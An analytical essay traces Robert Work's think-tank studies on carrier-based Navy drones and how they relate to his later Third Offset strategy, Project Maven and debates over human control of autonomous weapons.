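The Navy had already tried an armed drone, DASH, which it developed in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The 2,100-pound drone helicopter could carry a torpedo up to 30 miles from a destroyer or frigate. The Navy built 746 and lost over half. Ehrhard and Work blamed unfinished flight controls and poor training. The Navy also reprimanded captains who lost a drone, so captains let their crews practise less, which led to more crashes.

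One retired captain told Ehrhard that carrier pilots flying near these ships "did not want to be in the air with that crazy thing". They did not want drones aboard their own ships either. In 1969 and 1970 the Navy flew more than 30 missions with a jet-powered reconnaissance drone launched from carriers, then ended the experiment, partly because aviators thought it disrupted work on deck. The Air Force flew more than 3,500 combat missions with the same type of drone.

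The aviators' concern was serious because a drone that stopped in the wrong place could block the deck while piloted aircraft were running out of fuel overhead. A carrier operates about 70 aircraft from a deck of 4.5 acres, where crews move, fuel and arm some while others take off and land. Drones' good safety record on runways was only partly reassuring, because a runway does not move and usually has more room for mistakes.

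In 2007 Ehrhard and Work accepted this and said a cautious programme was "warranted", even if the law had not required one. By 2008 they were calling the Navy's approach "rather timid". Naval officers between the world wars, they wrote, had never doubted that aircraft would improve the fleet. In a footnote to their earlier paper, however, they had noted that the president of the Naval War College was still arguing against a navy built around carriers in September 1941.

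The studies' better evidence came from gaps in the Navy's UCAS-D programme. It would test launching, landing and moving a drone around the deck, but not several drones attacking together. Nor would it test refuelling in the air, although the Pentagon had ordered a drone that could do this. In August 2007, the month the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $636 million contract for the trials, Navy planners merged their plans for the operational drone with those for a future fighter called the F/A-XX. That aircraft was due around 2025, and the Navy had not decided whether it would have a pilot.

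The budget cut that Ehrhard and Work stressed is weaker evidence of Navy reluctance, because Congress made it against the Navy's request. For 2007 the Navy asked for $239 million. A Senate committee wanted to give it nothing, a House committee wanted to cut $50 million, and Congress settled on $100 million. The cut delayed the carrier trials from 2011 to 2013. The year after the cut, both chambers supported full funding.

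### What became of the carrier drone

The X-47B first flew in February 2011. On 14 May 2013 the carrier George H.W. Bush launched one by catapult, and on 10 July the drone landed aboard the same ship. In August 2014 an X-47B operated from another carrier alongside a piloted F/A-18. In April 2015 it took fuel from a tanker in flight, the test Ehrhard and Work had wanted the Navy to restore.

These trials largely answered the safety objection, although a few carefully prepared flights are much easier than daily operations with a full deck. They did not test the larger military argument, because the X-47B dropped no weapons and never faced real air defences.

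For its next programme, Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS), the Navy leaned towards a drone that would mainly carry out surveillance in lightly defended airspace. Critics in Congress wanted a stealthy, long-range bomber much closer to the one in the two papers. In February 2016, while Work was Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon turned UCLASS into a programme for an unmanned tanker.

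Boeing won the contract for the tanker, the MQ-25, in August 2018. In June 2021 its test aircraft became the first drone to refuel another aircraft in flight. The first production MQ-25 was due to fly in 2025, but the flight slipped into 2026. The tanker can extend the short range of carrier fighters and make them less dependent on land-based tankers. It can't raise the ten-hour limit on a pilot's endurance, and it is not meant to enter defended airspace.

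The Navy has since returned to developing combat drones. In 2025 Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman were working on early designs for its "collaborative combat aircraft", which would fly from carriers alongside piloted fighters, and Lockheed Martin was working on the system to control them. The Navy wanted these drones to be cheap enough to lose some, whereas Ehrhard and Work had wanted a stealthy aircraft that could patrol for two days far from any pilot. The F/A-XX went ahead as a piloted fighter. The Navy still has no squadron of carrier combat drones. Ehrhard and Work had expected one between 2020 and 2023.

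## How much of Work's Pentagon case for autonomy was already in these studies?

Work left CSBA for the Navy three months after it published *Charting a Course*. The Senate confirmed him as Under Secretary on 19 May 2009, and he led reviews of the Navy's forces, shipbuilding and spending, according to CHIPS Magazine's *Interview with the Under Secretary of the Navy Robert O. Work* (2011). He then ran the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, for about a year. In 2014 he returned to the Pentagon as Deputy Secretary of Defense, its second-ranking official, and stayed until 2017. By June 2018 he was back at CNAS as an adviser, warning that China had its own strategy to offset American strengths that included attacking the networks US forces depend on (Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS' Work on China's Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages* (2018)).

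Work kept using his CSBA vocabulary in government. In a January 2012 speech he still described the fleet as a Total Force Battle Network, now with unmanned systems "in all three dimensions", in the words of the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Naval Century and Global American Sea Power*.

### Robots as a way to afford a larger force

Work made his fullest argument for military robots while at CNAS. In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley, the think tank's director of studies, published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. They used "YY" instead of a specific year to avoid an argument about dates.

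*20YY* (Work and Brimley 2014) started from the spread of guided weapons. The United States had held a near monopoly on these weapons, and on the networks that aim them, since the end of the Cold War, but was now losing it. A force needs enough ships, aircraft and vehicles to absorb losses against an enemy who can hit most of what he aims at. But US forces were likely to shrink, because the cost of pay and benefits for each active-duty service member had risen 57 percent between 2001 and 2012, and each new generation of crewed ships and aircraft cost more than the last.

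Work and Brimley saw robots as a solution. They imagined swarms of cheap drones, built in the expectation that many would be lost. The swarm would jam and confuse the enemy's defences, find targets and report them to human controllers, who could authorise an attack. Defending against it would be expensive. Work and Brimley noted that firing two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, at every incoming ballistic missile was already a losing proposition in a long fight.

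They thought commercial companies would develop most of the technology, so rivals could get it as easily as the United States could. They called robotic warfare "no longer a matter of if, but only a matter of when".

They also worried that drones would make a crisis harder to control. In September 2013 a Chinese military drone flew towards islands that Japan controls and China claims, and Japan sent up fighters in response. In 2008, Ehrhard and Work had suggested that uncertainty about stealthy drones overhead might make a hostile state more cautious. By 2014 Work was giving more weight to the risk of miscalculation.

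### The Third Offset and its five building blocks

CNAS, which published *20YY*, later called it the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset Strategy, the effort for which Work is best known. CNAS isn't a neutral judge of its own paper, but the paper and the strategy have a lot in common.

An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strengths without matching them tank for tank. Work explained the history in the Brookings Institution's *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016). In the 1950s, planners told President Eisenhower that deterring the Soviet Union with conventional forces would take 92 NATO divisions. He thought this too expensive and relied on battlefield nuclear weapons instead. After the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear arms, the Pentagon turned to guided weapons and battle networks. Work believed that Russia and China had since roughly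 caught up in those too.

Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech at CNAS, named five building blocks for a third offset.

| Building block | What it means | Work's example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning systems | Software that learns from data and can react faster than people | An aircraft meets an unfamiliar electronic signal and works out a response during the same mission |
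| Human-machine collaboration | A computer helps a person make a decision | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which combines information from all around the aircraft in one display |
| Assisted human operations | Equipment that helps a person fight | Wearable electronics and perhaps powered exoskeletons |
| Human-machine combat teaming | People and unmanned vehicles carry out a mission together | The Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone |
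| Network-enabled autonomous weapons | Weapons that keep working under jamming and cyber attack | A guided bomb modified to work without GPS |

A "learning network" would connect all five. Work described seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One flies high and watches how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something new, it reports back, and a learning machine recommends a change. The commander then adjusts the software of the next seven missiles.

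Work expected the 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test these ideas.

### Who decides to fire?

In the same speech, Work said that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force". He made an exception for defence against attacks too fast for people to handle, such as a large missile salvo. At Brookings a year later, he noted that the Navy's Aegis air-defence system had included an automatic setting since 1986. He would also let machines respond on their own to cyber attacks and in electronic warfare. But he said a human would make the decision in every offensive use of lethal force.

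One of Work's examples at Brookings stretches this rule. Before a Second World War battle near Saipan, the commander of the carrier Lexington's aircraft told his pilots to look first for a Japanese carrier to attack, then a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on down to supply vessels. Work said that commanders would give autonomous weapons the same kind of list.

A person would then choose the types of target and their order, while the weapon would find and select the individual ship. Nobody would check that selection, so the weapon could mistake a merchant ship for a naval supply vessel without anyone catching the error. This gives people much less control than they had in the 2008 carrier-drone paper, which kept a "man-in-the-loop" for decisions, or in the 2014 swarm, where a human authorised attacks. Work and Brimley had also predicted in *20YY* that a human would have to stay in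 the loop in fewer cases.

On 26 April 2017 Work took his best-known practical step, which involved no weapons, by signing the memo published as the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team reported directly to him, and its first task was to help analysts with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. It would label data, develop or buy software to detect and classify objects, and add the software to existing systems in 90-day stages.

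The Department of Defense said the first version of the software would detect 38 classes of objects. The team began with six members, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that forces fighting the Islamic State were soon using its software.

Breaking Defense (2017) correctly reassured readers that the memo did not let an AI launch weapons, but identifying targets is a large part of attacking them. Work and Brimley had observed that finding and tracking a terrorist usually takes far more effort than the final strike.

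### What the CSBA papers already contained

Several parts of the later case appear almost complete in the CSBA papers. The clearest example is the battle network, the standard by which CSBA's summary of the 2009 study judges the Navy. At Brookings, Work illustrated the idea with Britain's air defences in 1940, in which radar and human spotters reported to underground command centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft guns. The network had been a way to design and judge a fleet, but by 2016 Work also wanted to put artificial intelligence into it.

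The CSBA papers are just as clear about the threat from opponents with guided missiles, which is the main concern of the 2009 study. *20YY* adds that armed groups could pose a similar threat with guided rockets and mortars.

Fighting from longer range is more prominent in the earlier studies, where it is the main reason for the carrier drone. In 2015 Work still listed breaking into a region defended by long-range missiles as one of the Pentagon's three hardest problems. *20YY* also mentions that longer-range drones could operate from as far away as Diego Garcia and Australia. But Work's later solutions relied more on large numbers and fast decisions than on aircraft range.

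The CSBA studies also include the complaint that the armed services underfund new systems. Ehrhard and Work borrowed the term "defense infanticide" from Jim Thomas, a former Pentagon official, to describe how established programmes kill new ones by taking their money. In *20YY*, Work and Brimley expected the services to protect existing equipment as budgets fell.

As Deputy Secretary, Work had a chance to address this, with mixed results. At Brookings he said that the Pentagon had started demonstrations in many fields, but that "we don't have the tails in our budget to sustain them". He and Ashton Carter, the Secretary of Defense, had deliberately started them without that funding so that the next administration could choose among them. This also exposed the new projects to the danger Work had described in 2008.

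The CSBA papers contain only hints of human-machine teaming and of machines that make decisions. Ehrhard and Work gave examples of both, such as two test drones that divided an attack between them in 2005, but did not develop them into a general theory of how people and machines should share tasks.

The studies also contain only a hint of the argument that robots could save on personnel. The 2009 study recommended smaller crews because crew size was the largest influence on a ship's lifetime cost. By 2012, however, Work was saying that the Navy's experiment with smaller crews had gone "too far".

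The early work lacks two ideas, the cheap, expendable swarm and the learning machine. The carrier drone was supposed to survive through stealth, not numbers, and the carrier-drone papers don't discuss software that improves from data. They present automated target recognition as a way to ease the load on data links. Project Maven was similar, but it was meant to relieve the analysts who had to watch the video.

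### Where else the ideas could have come from

The fleet studies and the later case both drew on older ideas, so these similarities do not show that the second grew out of the first. In 2015 Work credited Andrew Marshall, the head of the Office of Net Assessment, with predicting in 1993 that opponents would one day match US guided weapons. In November 1993 Michael Vickers wrote a draft paper for the office on what such a war might look like. From 1995 to 2000 the office sponsored war games against an imaginary rival with roughly equal weapons and networks. The games were set in "20XX", a name Work and Brimley adapted for their own paper. The threat at the centre of Work's thinking was therefore familiar in the Pentagon a decade before *Winning the Race*.

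*20YY* does acknowledge in a note that much of its thinking about guided weapons came from a year-long discussion in 2006 between Work and his CSBA colleague Barry Watts, which Watts developed into a 2007 study. But the paper's 70 notes cite neither the fleet studies nor the carrier-drone papers. They do cite a 2007 CSBA paper on overseas bases that Work wrote with Krepinevich, so he was willing to cite his own work from that period. By Work's account, CSBA influenced *20YY* mainly through his conversations with Watts.

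Even the argument for the carrier drone came partly from official policy. Ehrhard and Work took the drone's four main requirements (range, persistence, stealth and networking) from the 2006 defence review, in which the Pentagon had ordered the Navy to develop such an aircraft.

Cebrowski is a more plausible source for the idea of large numbers. His proposed fleet of many small, fast ships is closer to the swarms in *20YY* than either of Work's own fleets. At Brookings, Work called the Third Offset a continuation of a line of thought that included "transformation", the Rumsfeld-era programme that Cebrowski's office served. But there is no direct evidence that Work took the idea from him, and *20YY* cites John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation on swarming. Work and Brimley also rejected the belief, common among enthusiasts for military networks in the 1990s, that better information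 would lift the fog of war and make wars short and clean.

The emphasis on learning machines came later. *20YY* has a passage on artificial intelligence but does not single out machine learning. Less than two years later, Work put learning systems first among his five building blocks. He said the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, had told him that artificial intelligence and autonomy were the competition the United States most needed to win.

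Work had written at length about his interest in robots before the board gave its advice, but the advice probably helped turn his attention to machine learning. Advances in the technology probably helped too. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field advanced quickly after that. Without that progress, Project Maven's plan to add object recognition to working systems in 90-day stages would have made little sense.

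### The objections, and how Work answered them

At the 2015 event, Brimley told Work he had heard complaints around the Pentagon that enthusiasts for new technology neglect training and readiness and forget that people fight wars. Work replied that the whole purpose was to make people more effective. He said that between the world wars the Germans had combined radios, aircraft and armoured vehicles into a new way of fighting, and then trained people for it. He admitted that the Pentagon had spent less time on infantry combat than on getting forces into a defended region.

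Others in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could protect a learning network from attack. Work answered that good design and "learning defenses" would make it possible, but he gave no evidence. Cote had raised the danger that an enemy might cut a machine's data links. If the machine learns, an enemy might also corrupt what it learns. Work acknowledged this second danger in 2016 and said he had asked the Defense Science Board to study it.

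At Brookings, the journalist Sydney Freedberg asked about people who trust machines too much, like drivers who follow satellite navigation into a lake. Work said the services should pick commanders who consider the machine's advice and then use their own experience. If commanders simply followed the advice, he said, the military might as well go fully automatic. This is sensible, but even a good commander will find it hard to overrule a machine that is usually right, especially with seconds to decide.

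Work's favourite evidence for human-machine teams is also weaker now. In both *20YY* and the 2015 speech he pointed to chess, where amateurs with ordinary computers had beaten grandmasters and chess programs in 2005. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. War is much less orderly than chess, so people may keep their advantage for longer. But if machines eventually do better without human help, the case for human control will have to rest on law and morality, which Work mentioned only briefly.

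Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, has a more practical objection. Fabey reported in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* that Clark used war games to argue that teaming manned and unmanned systems makes both worse. A stealthy fighter or submarine can stay hidden only if the drone beside it is equally hard to detect. A drone that stealthy, with enough range to keep up, will be too expensive to buy in large numbers or to lose. Clark wanted the Navy to develop more operations that use unmanned systems alone.

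Work partly answered this in *20YY*, where swarms survive through numbers and don't need stealth. But a cheap swarm could still give away the position of a stealthy aircraft flying with it. The 2008 carrier drone avoids much of this problem because it was meant to patrol for days far from any pilot. Here Clark is closer to Work's earlier position than to his later one.

### Work and the Navy's drones after 2014

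Work's part in the 2016 decision to turn UCLASS, the planned carrier drone, into a tanker is unclear. As deputy secretary, he oversaw the Pentagon's budget process and could have influenced the decision, but his major speeches on the Third Offset do not explain it. His examples of aircraft teaming in December 2015 were the Apache and a Navy patrol aircraft, each paired with a drone, and neither flies from a carrier. Whatever his part, his appointment did not save the combat drone he had promoted at CSBA.

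Work later returned to the subject as a member of the Navy's Science and Technology Board. The board's report, *The Path Forward on Unmanned Systems*, is dated December 2024 and became more widely known in 2025. Christine Fox, a former acting Deputy Secretary of Defense, led the effort, so the report doesn't represent Work's views alone. Galdorisi (2025), in *The Department of the Navy's Science and Technology Board Accelerates the Journey*, connected the report to the Navy's aim of a "hybrid fleet" of 350 crewed ships and 150 large unmanned vessels.

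The board advised the Navy to experiment with unmanned systems and build prototypes during its current five-year budget plan, build the supporting infrastructure during the next, and buy the systems in large numbers during the one after that. Following those steps in order would put large purchases about a decade away, so the board urged the Navy to work on all three at once and warned against a "bureaucratically comfortable" pace. It was thinking particularly of a war over Taiwan or in the South China Sea. According to Galdorisi, Congress was reluctant to pay for large numbers of unmanned ships until the Navy could explain how it would use them.
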